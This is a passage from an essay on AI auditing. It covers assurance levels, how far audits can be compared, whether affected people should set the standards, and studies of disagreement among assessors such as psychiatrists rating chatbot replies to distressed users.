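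An AAL-1 audit can reveal dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. It cannot establish whether staff do what the documents describe. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues count the evaluation organisation METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits.

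At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, confirms that the audited model is the one customers use, and compares records of release decisions with the official policy. This should expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but a company could still hide an entire training run.

An AAL-3 auditor may look into anything and follows major decisions as the company makes them. Detailed accounts of computing power should reveal any large secret training run. But someone who believed the company would take every opportunity to cheat would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high, and would need AAL-4 instead. At that level, auditors would arrive unannounced, offer rewards to whistleblowers and destructively test samples of hardware for tampering. Brundage and colleagues compare this to verifying an arms-control treaty,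 and suggest that the United States and China might need it to check each other's compliance with shared safety standards.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It roughly estimates the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4. Its dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depended on large investments starting soon, and it described AAL-4 as infeasible at the time of publication. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, which is a reason to treat those dates as optimistic.

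### How a stated level helps readers compare audits

Suppose a developer claims that it never releases a model without its safety team's approval. An AAL-1 auditor reads the policy, interviews the head of the team and reports no problems. An AAL-2 auditor goes through the release records and finds that two of the last 12 models went out without approval. The two reports are compatible, because the AAL-1 auditor took the company's account on trust and had little chance of finding the missing approvals. If two AAL-2 auditors disagreed about the same records, one of them would probably have made a mistake, or they would have understood "approval" differently.

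The level also affects how much a clean report should reassure anyone. Suppose that one in five developers has broken this promise, that an audit detects a broken promise with probability d, and that auditors never accuse a developer that has kept its word. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a developer with a clean report has broken its promise anyway is:

0.2 × (1 − d) / [0.2 × (1 − d) + 0.8]

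With invented detection rates (d) of 0.3 for AAL-1 and 0.8 for AAL-2, this probability is about 15% after a clean AAL-1 report and 5% after a clean AAL-2 report. The four levels rank audits by depth but have no measured detection rates, and Brundage and colleagues describe them as preliminary sketches. A reader can therefore tell that one audit was deeper than another, but not how much more weight to give it.

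Two audits at the same level may also cover different things. An AAL-2 audit of a company's defences against theft doesn't show how its chatbot treats a distressed teenager. The paper therefore recommends that each report state its scope and reasoning as well as its level, and that certificates lapse or drop to a lower level when the system changes significantly.

Readers may soon have several audits to compare. In September 2026, six leading companies signed a White House accord, which *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes as self-regulatory. They have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), although the pledges are voluntary and there is no deadline for finishing the audits. Desai warns in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that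 two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments of vastly different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does allow this. If each report stated the level of the audit, readers could see how the audits differed in depth, but not whether the auditor was qualified or independent.

### A lax promise kept and a strict promise broken

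Suppose two companies offer chatbots to the public, and each has promised that its chatbot will direct users who hint at self-harm towards help. The lax company promises to do this in at least 60% of such conversations, and the strict company in at least 99%. Auditors put both chatbots through the same 1,000 simulated conversations, at the same assurance level:

| | Lax company | Strict company |
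|---|---|---|
| Promised rate | 60% | 99% |
| Measured rate | 70% | 96% |
| Conversations without help | 300 | 40 |
| Did it keep its promise? | Yes | No |
| Does it meet an outside minimum of 90%? | No | Yes |

Almost any competent auditor would pass the lax company on its promise and fail the strict one, whose result is too far below 99% to be bad luck. Yet the lax company's chatbot leaves more than seven times as many people without help, so anyone who took "pass" to mean "safer" would choose the wrong chatbot.

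The audits are comparable as findings about honesty and reliability, but not about ethics. They also give companies an incentive to promise less. The strict company could pass next year by lowering its promise to 95%, without improving any conversations. A company could pass even more easily by promising nothing specific.

Defenders of claim-checking can reply that auditors should publish the measured rates alongside the verdicts. A reader who sees 70% and 96% will not be misled by the verdicts. This reply is good as long as both companies face the same test. If the lax company is allowed to choose its own test, it can count only users who say outright that they want to die, and its rate may rise to 95%.

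*Frontier AI Auditing* partly anticipates this problem by having auditors define their own measures instead of accepting the company's. This makes the measures harder to game, but auditors could then disagree about which ones to use. One auditor might count a reply as help if it contains the number of a crisis line, while another might also require the chatbot to respond to what the user said. Their choice depends on what they think a chatbot owes someone in distress. The paper proposes that auditors apply predefined criteria, but says these do not yet exist in enough detail for frontier AI.

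### Whether an outside minimum brings the ethical questions back

The more important reply is that checking promises is only part of the audit that Brundage and colleagues propose. Regulation and best practice would set a minimum that no company could lower by promising less. With a minimum of 90%, the lax company would fail and the strict company would pass, but the auditor should still report that the strict company broke its promise. Readers would then learn separately whether each company is honest and whether its product is acceptable.

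Existing law sets few minimum standards. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, lets companies design their own risk practices and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that regulations contain few substantive standards and generally just require companies to have some kind of safety policy. An auditor who applies such a law therefore mostly evaluates a company against its own promises.

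The gaps are largest where people are most likely to disagree about ethics. According to the same paper, company policies, the Californian and New York laws and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all fully cover information security. But the two state laws do not cover emergent social phenomena, so an auditor of the two chatbots would find no minimum rate for responses to self-harm in either law.

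Best practice has a different weakness, because it depends on what other companies do. Homewood and colleagues note that some companies, including Meta and OpenAI, define acceptable risk partly in relation to what competitors have released. If every company promises only to add no more risk than is already on the market, then after one reckless release all the others can relax their safeguards without breaking that promise.

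A legislature or regulator could fix these problems by setting the minimum itself, but it would have to justify the number. At 90%, one distressed user in ten gets no help. A chatbot tuned to reach 99% might bring up crisis lines with people who are merely sad, some of whom would find this intrusive and stop confiding in it. People who care most about preventing deaths will want a higher minimum than people who care most about leaving users alone. A standards committee faces the same kind of choice when it writes a threshold, and the objection that the committee has no mandate applies here too.

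The ethical questions return, but checking claims still makes them easier to argue about. Auditors can establish the 70% and the 96% before anyone has agreed on a minimum, and the figures remain useful if the minimum later changes. Brundage and colleagues mention proposals for governments to set the acceptable level of risk and let private bodies find efficient ways to meet it. People who might turn to the chatbot in a crisis would then have at most an indirect say in how often it may fail.

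## The case for letting affected people set the norms

A fourth view is that the people a system affects should decide what counts as harm and how much is too much. None of the approaches so far gives people who turn to a chatbot in a crisis a direct say in how often it may fail. Supporters of this view distrust agreement among professionals because auditors with similar training, clients and software tend to notice the same problems and overlook the same ones. Their agreement may only show that they share a narrow outlook.

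*Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in which 16 queer people audited four kinds of AI system. One was a filter that removes "sexually explicit" pictures from social media. The participants asked who had defined "sexually explicit" and whose norms the definition encoded. Two conventional auditors could instead accept the platform's definition, count the pictures the filter classifies correctly, and agree perfectly. But if the people who labelled the training pictures thought drag performers more indecent than other performers, a filter that copied their judgments faithfully would score well on accuracy and still remove pictures it should have left alone.

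Supporters give two reasons for letting affected people set the norms, and these reasons lead to different audits. The first is that affected people know things auditors don't. If this were the only reason, auditors could interview them and still set the norms themselves. The second is that people who are harmed by a system's errors are entitled to say how much harm they will accept, as a patient decides whether to risk an operation. By this reasoning, professionals should not overrule them even when the professionals are better informed.

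The evidence for the first reason is suggestive. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a paper on auditing tools for teachers in Hawai'i, cites earlier work in which communities found culturally specific harms that standard evaluations had missed. But Pranav and colleagues did not compare their workshop with a conventional audit. Their participants worked in AI, and each group had only 30 minutes for its analysis. The four groups reached similar findings, perhaps because they all filled in the same worksheet.

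### What professional auditors look at

Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) carried out the first broad survey of AI auditing, *Who Audits the Auditors?* They identified 438 people and 189 organisations involved in auditing AI or in related work, received 152 replies to a questionnaire and interviewed ten leading figures. Of the 46 auditors who answered the question, 19 (41%) considered it critical to involve the people most at risk of harm. Only two of them linked to any documentation showing they had done so, though client confidentiality may partly explain this.

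More than three-quarters of the auditors checked the training data or the system's statistical performance, but only about half checked whether people had a working way to report harm or appeal a decision. Age, race and sex were the only protected characteristics that more than half considered. When the researchers asked about transgender and intersex people, an executive at pymetrics, which sells tools for screening job candidates, replied that the law did not require its clients to test for effects on groups that are "very, very small". Two auditors who both leave out these groups will agree with each other but miss any discrimination against those groups.

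Costanza-Chock and colleagues made six recommendations:

1. Require the owners and operators of AI systems to undergo independent audits against clearly defined standards. Some 95% of respondents wanted mandatory audits, though more than half of these would limit them to high-stakes systems.
2. Tell people when an algorithm is making decisions about them.
3. Require disclosure of the main findings of audits, so that others can review them. In principle, 82% agreed.
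4. Take account of harm in the real world, with standard ways to report incidents and respond to them.
5. Involve the people most likely to be harmed directly in audits.
6. Evaluate auditors formally, and consider accrediting them.

The first four had wide support, but the last two were more controversial among auditors. Even the fifth does not require auditors to let affected people set the norms. An auditor could satisfy it by interviewing rejected job applicants and then applying a threshold they had never seen.

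Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez interviewed 34 auditors from 23 organisations in seven countries for *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024). The audits focused on bias, privacy and explainability, largely because auditors and their clients were preparing for regulation. Auditors spent most of their time with technical and governance teams and sought out members of the public in only a few cases. Some built fairer versions of a client's model but let the client set the norm by choosing between fairness and performance.

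Both studies use data from 2022 or earlier, before the EU adopted its AI Act, and concentrate on professionals. Schiff and colleagues interviewed only people in the private sector, so they would have missed many of the activists and journalists who start from an affected person's complaint. The studies are good evidence that professional auditors look at a limited range of things, but they don't show how many verdicts would change if the range were wider.

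### Rituals and audit washing

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that audits can satisfy everyone while revealing little. Since the early 1980s, auditing in Britain and North America had spread from company accounts to hospitals, teaching and the environment. Power traced this to political demands for accountability, which audits seemed to meet. But auditors cannot watch every doctor treat every patient, so they check the hospital's system of controls, and the hospital learns to produce the records they want. The audit can then become a "ritual of verification" that reassures outsiders even though nobody has examined the treatment.

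Even if everyone involved was sincere, a chatbot company could end up in the same position if auditors counted a manager's signatures on self-harm complaints the manager had never read.

"Audit washing", by analogy with greenwashing, means using an audit to make a product look more acceptable than the audit justifies. Costanza-Chock and colleagues describe two such disputes. HireVue, a company that screens job candidates, commissioned an audit, and critics accused it of misrepresenting the results and keeping the report behind a non-disclosure agreement. Pymetrics drew criticism for promoting a study as a "third-party audit" when it had paid for the work and several of its employees were co-authors. In September 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, warned in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system of outside assessment could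 protect AI companies more than people.

Power's argument is a reason to distrust easy agreement, but it also applies to public participation. A company could easily add community consultation to its list of controls and have an auditor confirm that it was done. One auditor at a social media company told Costanza-Chock and colleagues about workshops with "lots of sticky notes put places" that had never led to a change in a model. *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, a study of citizens' juries on AI ethics, found that the juries helped people to be heard but narrowed the problems jurors could raise, and that the results risked being as generic as the guidelines they were meant to improve on.

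### How 110 members of the public judged government systems

In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) studied how ordinary people reason when they audit AI. They recruited 110 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and used 13 scenarios in which AI informs government decisions. These included allocating housing funds, detecting immigration fraud and coordinating solar and wind power. Each participant assessed up to three scenarios.

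Participants first watched a three-minute video about bias in AI and answered two questions about it. They then read a worked example in which Eric, a fictional social worker, audited a hiring tool. For each government system, they rated the risk of a mistake from 1 to 5, described what might go wrong, marked the groups it might harm and chose the one designers should focus on most.

Participants had similar general ideas about fairness, with 90% agreeing that AI should consider people's needs and well-being and 74% rejecting the idea that it should rely only on objective data. Each person was also fairly consistent in how strictly they judged the systems, so someone who thought one system very risky tended to think the same of the others. Differences between people accounted for about 37% of the variation in ratings that the scenario did not explain.

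Jackson and colleagues call this "principled subjectivity", meaning that people apply their own values consistently while adapting to the case. The word "principled" may be generous, because a questionnaire about participants' personal values did not predict their ratings, and a person who prefers high numbers would look just as consistent. Participants' general ideas about fairness were also less consistent than they seem. About half agreed that algorithms should pursue their main goals and "not consider people's needs or well-being", but 90% had agreed with the opposite, so at least 39% must have endorsed both statements.

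Participants' risk ratings did vary by scenario, averaging 4.33 for detecting immigration fraud and 3.20 for coordinating renewable energy. Ratings also tended to rise with the severity scores Jackson and colleagues had given the scenarios, but only by 0.14 per point. Participants rated a tool for evaluating teaching materials slightly riskier than a housing tool (4.00 against 3.86), although the researchers had given the teaching tool the lowest severity score, 1, and the housing tool the highest, 5. The researchers treat agreement with their own scores as a sign of good judgement, but anyone who thinks the public should set the norms has to consider that the researchers may have scored the teaching tool too low.

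In 81.5% of cases, participants named at least one of the groups that the researchers expected a system to harm. On average, they named about half of the expected groups. They usually noticed risks to people of a particular race or national origin but often missed parents and older people, so a lay panel can also overlook some affected groups.

Participants did not always prioritize the groups they thought a system might harm. They more often marked veterans and parents as likely to be harmed than chose them as the designers' main concern, and did the reverse for poor people. The evidence for this gap is weak, because the deviations from the expected pattern are all below the usual cut-off of about 2 standard units and the paper reports no overall test result. The gap also may not be a failing, since participants could mark any number of groups as harmed but had to pick one to put first,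 and someone who notices a risk to veterans can reasonably think that poverty matters more.

The study shows that people with a few minutes' training can distinguish between cases. It provides less evidence about affected people, because the participants were online workers who may have had no stake in the systems, and Eric's concern for disadvantaged groups may have influenced their answers.

### Who counts as affected

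Before affected people can set the norms, somebody has to decide who they are. COMPAS most obviously affects defendants, but it also affects victims and neighbours, because a false negative can mean that the court releases someone who goes on to commit another crime. Many victims and neighbours will want a different balance of errors than defendants do. The picture filter likewise affects the performers whose pictures it removes, the users who would rather not see explicit pictures, and the workers who label disturbing material to train it. Pranav and colleagues devoted a separate scenario to such workers.

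Interests can also conflict within one person. The workshop participants who examined a therapy chatbot for queer young people found many possible harms, including an inadequate response to suicidal users. They also acknowledged that for someone with no safe access to a sympathetic therapist, the benefit of having the chatbot might outweigh those harms. A strict norm would protect some users but take the service away from others.

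Voting settles conflicts between groups in favour of the larger one. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) point out that AI systems already do this when they learn from the majority opinion of their data labellers. In their alternative, the system models each labeller separately, and the user explicitly chooses the make-up of a simulated jury, for example by giving more seats to women and black people when it judges online abuse. In a trial, practitioners chose diverse juries that changed 14% of the classifications.

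Choosing the jury therefore changes the verdict, and an auditor who can choose it has as much influence as one who can choose the threshold. Random selection would remove that influence, but it can leave out the people a system harms. If one person in 20 belongs to the harmed group, a random jury of 12 will have no member of that group 54% of the time (0.95¹²). Reserving seats fixes this, but people then have to settle how many seats each group should have, which standards committees also argue about when deciding their own membership.

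### Whether lay panels are more consistent

Individual lay auditors do not seem to agree much with one another. In the study by Jackson and colleagues, differences between scenarios accounted for only about 11% of the variation in risk ratings. If two people had rated all the scenarios separately, the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement would have been roughly 0.11, close to chance.

Larger panels would do better, because individual differences partly cancel out. If the scenario accounts for a share s of the variation in one person's ratings, its share of the variation in the average of k independent ratings is:

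s / [s + (1 − s)/k]

With s at 0.11, this gives about 0.60 for panels of 12 and 0.79 for panels of 30, so two panels of 30 from the same population should produce fairly similar averages. The calculation would work equally well for 30 professionals, so it supports using large panels but not choosing lay people over professionals. It also would not help if one panel consisted of landlords and the other of tenants.

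Members of real panels also talk to each other. In *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) reconvened the same online jurors under new pseudonyms, so that they did not realise they had deliberated together before. The legal news site JD Supra quotes their conclusion that trust in groups is "well founded — but only when they deliberate". This is encouraging evidence that one jury can repeat its decisions, but auditors also need to know whether two different juries would agree. *Online Deliberation Design* (2013), a review, found mixed results when researchers compared groups that deliberated with individuals who did not, mainly because groups can amplify their members' biases. It added that most of the negative findings came from groups without methods designed to prevent this.

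The best reply to the worry about inconsistency is that the main reason to ask affected people is to learn what they want, even if their answers conflict. If tenants and landlords want different things from a housing algorithm, two panels that disagree have reported a real difference. A group of professionals could miss that difference and agree with each other because none of them asked the tenants.

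### Dividing the work between the public and professionals

Supporters of this view could have the public set the norms and professionals test for them, so lay people would not need to carry out whole audits. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes something close to public norm-setting, in which two British citizens' juries, each with 18 members, met for five days. The jurors considered three AI systems that differed in accuracy and explainability, and voted for the one they preferred in each of four settings. They favoured accuracy in the two healthcare settings, but gave explainability at least as much weight in the other two. An auditor could use that result without having any opinion on the trade-off.

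For the crisis chatbots, the work might go as follows:

1. Professionals measure how often each chatbot directs distressed users to help, and how often it bothers users who are merely sad.
2. A panel that includes people who have been in such a crisis sees the figures and sets a minimum.
3. The panel also sorts a sample of the chatbots' replies into those that count as help and those that don't.
4. Professionals turn this into a written test, and the panel checks that the test sorts new replies as it would.
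5. Auditors apply the test to every chatbot.

Steps 3 and 4 exist because auditors could otherwise disagree about which replies count as help. If professionals alone decided this, they would set much of the norm themselves.

This arrangement addresses the complaint that standards committees have no mandate, but the norms it produces have the same weaknesses as other written criteria. A panel that takes five days cannot meet for every product, so it would have to set norms for whole categories of systems.

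Panels in different countries may also choose different minimums, as regulators might, so the same chatbot could pass in one country and fail in another. A harder problem arises if a panel sets a low minimum because most of its members never expect to need the chatbot. Human rights law exists partly to stop majorities from making that kind of decision about minorities, so even a well-run panel would need limits that it could not vote to remove.

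## Whether assessors disagree by mistake or over values

When two auditors disagree about a chatbot, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may want different things from it. Training, clearer rules and better evidence can reduce mistakes but cannot settle a conflict of values, because both auditors may already understand the rule and the evidence.

The choice between the four views therefore depends partly on how much disagreement comes from error and how much from values. If most of it is error, more precise criteria and deeper access to evidence should bring auditors together. If auditors disagree over values, a precise criterion will still make their verdicts match, but only because whoever wrote it took a side. Who writes the criterion then matters a great deal, as supporters of public norm-setting argue.

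*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) distinguishes two reasons why people give the same item different labels. One is "label noise", where the label someone reports doesn't match what they really think, which can come from tiredness, inattention or ambiguous instructions. The other is a systematic difference in how people interpret the criteria, which may reflect their culture or politics. An auditor whose label differs because they have a different idea of fairness has no mistake to correct, unlike one who ticked the wrong box.

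### Strictness, ranking and chance

A table of scores can help separate these causes. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, divides variation between judges into three kinds, and strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* illustrates them. Level noise is a constant difference in strictness, as when one judge gives bank robbers longer sentences than another. Pattern noise is a difference in how people respond to particular cases. Occasion noise is variation within one person, such as a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

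Suppose three auditors score four chatbots from 1 to 10 for how well they treat distressed users:

| | Chatbot 1 | Chatbot 2 | Chatbot 3 | Chatbot 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor A | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Auditor B | 8 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Auditor C | 7 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Average | 8 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 6 |

On average, A scores a point higher than B, and C a point lower. If strictness were the only difference, A would have given 9, 8, 6 and 5, and C would have given 7, 6, 4 and 3. But A scored chatbot 3 a point higher than that and chatbot 4 a point lower, while C did the reverse, so A ranks chatbot 3 above chatbot 4 and C ranks it below. The auditors gave chatbot 4 the same score only because their differences in strictness and ranking happened to cancel out.

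We can measure how much each difference matters by squaring the gap between each score and the average for that chatbot, then adding up the squares. The total is 12. Strictness accounts for 8 of this (four chatbots, each with gaps of 1, 0 and −1), and the remaining 4 comes from how A and C scored chatbots 3 and 4.

One round of scoring can't show whether that remaining third is a stable difference or chance. The auditors would have to score the chatbots again once they have forgotten their first answers. The difference is probably stable if A and C still rank chatbots 3 and 4 in opposite orders, and probably random if they don't. Random variation is almost always error, because few people's values change within a few days.

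A stable difference between assessors may still be a mistake. Suppose chatbot 3 is warm but never mentions that it is a machine, chatbot 4 is rather cold but mentions it in every reply, and C consistently scores chatbot 4 higher. C may believe that users deserve constant reminders, or may have misread a rubric that asks for one reminder at the start of a conversation. The scores would be the same either way, so somebody has to explain the rubric to C and see whether C's scores change.

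Differences in strictness are ambiguous too. If A just uses higher numbers, it makes sense to subtract a point from all of A's scores and add one to all of C's. But if A thinks chatbots should meet a lower standard, making this adjustment would overrule A without an argument. Some disagreements would also remain after the adjustment. With a pass mark of 6, A would still pass chatbot 3 and the others would still fail it.

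The mix of causes varies a lot between tasks. In Jackson and colleagues' study of the public, constant differences between people explained about 37% of the variation left after accounting for the scenario. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examined doctors' yes-or-no judgements on whether AI answers to health questions met particular criteria. Constant differences between the doctors explained only 2.4% of the variation, and the criterion explained about seven times as much. The paper attributes the remaining 81.8% to pattern and occasion noise. Some of it may instead reflect real differences between the answers, because the statistical model had no separate term for the answer.

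Few studies separate these components. According to *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026), earlier work on how experts assess research measured how much they disagreed but did not separate the disagreement into kinds. Readers therefore often have only a low kappa or intraclass correlation to go on.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

The most detailed evidence of a conflict over values comes from mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 replies from the AI models GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The researchers invented the users' messages, varying how serious the problem was and how openly the user described it. The replies covered risks such as encouraging suicide, going along with delusions and supporting drug use.

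The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together going through the rating scales, practising on other replies and discussing their differences. Each then rated every reply on eight five-point scales, without knowing which model had written it, for a total of 8,640 ratings. Afterwards, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes about their reasoning.

The intraclass correlations were as follows:

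| Scale | One psychiatrist's rating | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries (being clear about the AI's limits) | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |

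By a common convention, anything below 0.40 is poor, so every scale is poor for a single rater. This is less surprising given how much agreement varies in psychiatry. In field tests of the current diagnostic manual, agreement between clinicians ranged from a kappa of 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis, even though those clinicians had met the patients. Ratings outside medicine have similar problems. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of a typical performance rating relates to the employee's actual performance.

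Jafari and colleagues emphasise that the psychiatrists disagreed most where mistakes could be fatal. Their ratings lay an average of 0.598 points from the mean of the three on replies that risked supporting suicide, 0.566 on those that risked supporting self-harm, and 0.461 on those about ADHD. They disagreed slightly more than on suicide, at 0.602, about replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations. The gap between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02), but it is only about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale.

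In the interviews, each psychiatrist described a different outlook. Expert A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally accepted harmless replies even if they offered little help. Expert B worried about replies "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat" and never tries again. Expert C stressed that a reply suitable for one cultural community might be wrong for another, and that the AI can't determine how isolated a user is or whom they could turn to.

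The assessors disagreed most clearly about boundaries. C gave a high score only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, and C gave 332 of the 360 a score of 2. A only required that the reply suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy, and A's scores averaged 3.8. Both standards are defensible, since C's protects people who might mistake a chatbot for a clinician and A's avoids putting off people who have nobody else to talk to.

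A more precise rubric, such as one that capped replies at 2 unless they stated that they came from an AI, would probably have led A to score most replies as C did. But it would have imposed C's view, which A might still have thought wrong. Averaging has a similar problem. If A gives a reply a 4 and C gives it a 2, the average is 3, which is neither psychiatrist's judgement.

The statistics are weaker evidence of a value conflict than the interviews are. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which means less agreement than chance, and Jafari and colleagues interpret this as one rater scoring high whenever others scored low. But a constant difference in strictness can also make alpha negative. If one rater gave every reply a 2, another a 3 and a third a 4, alpha would be about −0.5, even though no two raters ranked any replies in opposite orders. The intraclass correlation for boundaries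 is slightly positive, which fits a difference in strictness better. They also note that C gave a 2 in 96% of the cases where A gave a 4, but C gave a 2 to 92% of all replies.

The harm scales are hard to interpret because 5 is the best score on every scale in the paper's methods section, but a high score on the harm scales means more harm in its results. C's averages on those scales were above 4.7. Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that C thought nearly every reply was extremely dangerous, and they see a single demanding outlook behind all of C's scores. But if 5 is the best score, C thought nearly every reply was safe, and was strict about disclaimers but relaxed about harm.

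The main limitation is that there were only three raters, one for each outlook, so nobody can tell how much of C's scoring reflects concern for culture and how much reflects C as an individual. Three other psychiatrists might have agreed much more or much less, and having the same three rate more replies would not have shown which. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and say that other panels need to repeat the study before anyone draws broader conclusions.

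Other limitations make it harder to tell error from a difference in values. Each psychiatrist rated each reply once, so the study could not measure random variation. The interviews came after the ratings, and people tend to make their past choices sound more principled than they were. All three psychiatrists trained in the United States, and the rubric was new. They saw single replies without the rest of a conversation, and B described having to imagine who was receiving each one. Two psychiatrists with the same values could give different scores because they imagined different patients.

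Even so, the study suggests that training alone is unlikely to make such raters agree. They had similar qualifications, the same instructions and a joint practice session, and on boundaries they could say exactly what they disagreed about.

### Ethics flags at a research conference

In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, tested agreement on a much bigger scale by sending a random tenth of the submitted papers to two committees that didn't know about each other. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) compared the results for 882 papers in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. Reviewers recommended whether to accept each paper and could also flag it for a separate ethics review, for example over concerns about discrimination, privacy or harmful uses.

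One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22. Only three papers were on both lists.

If the committees had flagged papers at random, the expected overlap would have been:

23 × 22 / 882 ≈ 0.57

The actual overlap was about five times as large as expected by chance. Chance would produce three or more shared papers less than 2% of the time, so the committees were responding to something in the papers. But 39 of the 42 flagged papers got the flag from only one committee, so whether a paper got an ethics review depended mostly on who read it. Kappa works out at about 0.11 for the flags, compared with just under 0.35 for the decision to accept or reject.

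Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to reviewers' uncertainty about which papers to flag. If they are right, much of it comes from unclear rules, and better guidance could reduce it. The review form asked whether the paper needed an ethics review and listed areas of concern, but did not say how serious a concern had to be. Some reviewers may also have noticed the same issue and disagreed about whether it mattered. Nobody asked them about this, so the figures don't show whether a reviewer who didn't flag a privacy problem overlooked it or thought it trivial.

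The organisers did ask this kind of question about acceptance. For the 203 papers on which the two committees disagreed, they showed the senior reviewers what the other committee had written, and received feedback on 99. In 48% of the responses, the senior reviewer said that the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45%, the reviewer stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7%, the reviewer thought the other committee had been right.

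Some of these disputes plainly came from errors, such as when one committee found an incorrect proof that the other had missed. Others were about how valuable the work was, which more careful reading might not resolve. The 45% who stood by their decision probably include people from both kinds of dispute, because people are slow to abandon a judgement they have already defended. Asking assessors to reconsider is still a useful test, but it is more reliable for identifying errors than differences in values, because an assessor who changes their mind has probably found a mistake, while one who doesn't may just be stubborn.

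For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions. This supports the earlier doubt that a second expert panel would agree with the first.

### Where assessors agree more

Assessors can agree quite well on what a document contains. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, studied how AI developers and outside researchers report on matters such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. Sixteen volunteers with backgrounds in AI research scored the reports, giving 0 for no evaluation of the topic, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results without enough explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation.

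Two volunteers independently scored each of 390 items. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75 for reports that developers published with their models and 0.83 for later reports. The two scores were identical for 333 items (85.4%) and differed by more than one point for only 15. This is good agreement, given that the pairs of volunteers varied from item to item.

However, the scoring guide did not require the volunteers to judge whether the evaluations were sound, the question on which their values were most likely to differ. A company that reports a score on a test for bias but explains little about how it ran the test gets a 2, whether the score is excellent or appalling.

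*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) required a little more judgement from its assessors. Two assessors scored 15 security controls, such as limiting who can access a system and scanning for known weaknesses, on each of two open-source projects for running AI models, KServe and vLLM. A rubric defined scores from 0 to 3, and a list specified which files counted as evidence for each control.

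The assessors gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases (60%) and were within one point in 29. Kappa was 0.41 unweighted and 0.58 with linear weights, which give partial credit for near misses.

Huang and colleagues published all 30 pairs of scores, so readers can look for the kinds of variation described above. The two assessors were almost equally strict, with average scores of 0.93 and 1.03. Some of their differences recurred on both projects. For publishing checksums, which let users confirm that a download is genuine, the first assessor gave a 1 and the second a 0. For plans to handle security incidents, the first gave a 1 and the second a 2. This suggests that each had a consistent way of reading the rubric. But their scores on scanning for weaknesses differed by two points in one direction on KServe and by one point in the other direction on vLLM, which looks more like chance. Two projects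 are too few to be sure of any of this.

Most of the disputes arose when the only evidence was narrative, such as documentation that described security scanning without any file to show that the scans ran automatically. The assessors looked at the evidence again and, if it was still ambiguous, kept the lower score. This rule puts the burden of proof on the project, and a team with good security but poor paperwork could reasonably complain. But neither assessor had to change their mind about what security is for, whereas one of the psychiatrists would have had to change their mind about how a chatbot should treat its users.

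### Why sustainability ratings diverge

Rating companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance is closer to an ethics audit, because the raters have to decide what good conduct is as well as measure it. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six major agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.55. A company in one agency's top tenth could be below average in another's ratings.

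Credit ratings from different agencies, by comparison, have a correlation of about 0.99. Credit agencies all estimate the chance that a borrower will default, and they work from accounts that follow mature reporting standards. ESG agencies have no equivalent shared definition of good performance. The divergence in ESG ratings also cannot come from companies shopping for a lenient rating, because investors, not the rated companies, pay the ESG agencies.

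Berg and colleagues split the disagreement into three parts:

- Scope: agencies consider different topics. One may include political lobbying while another ignores it.
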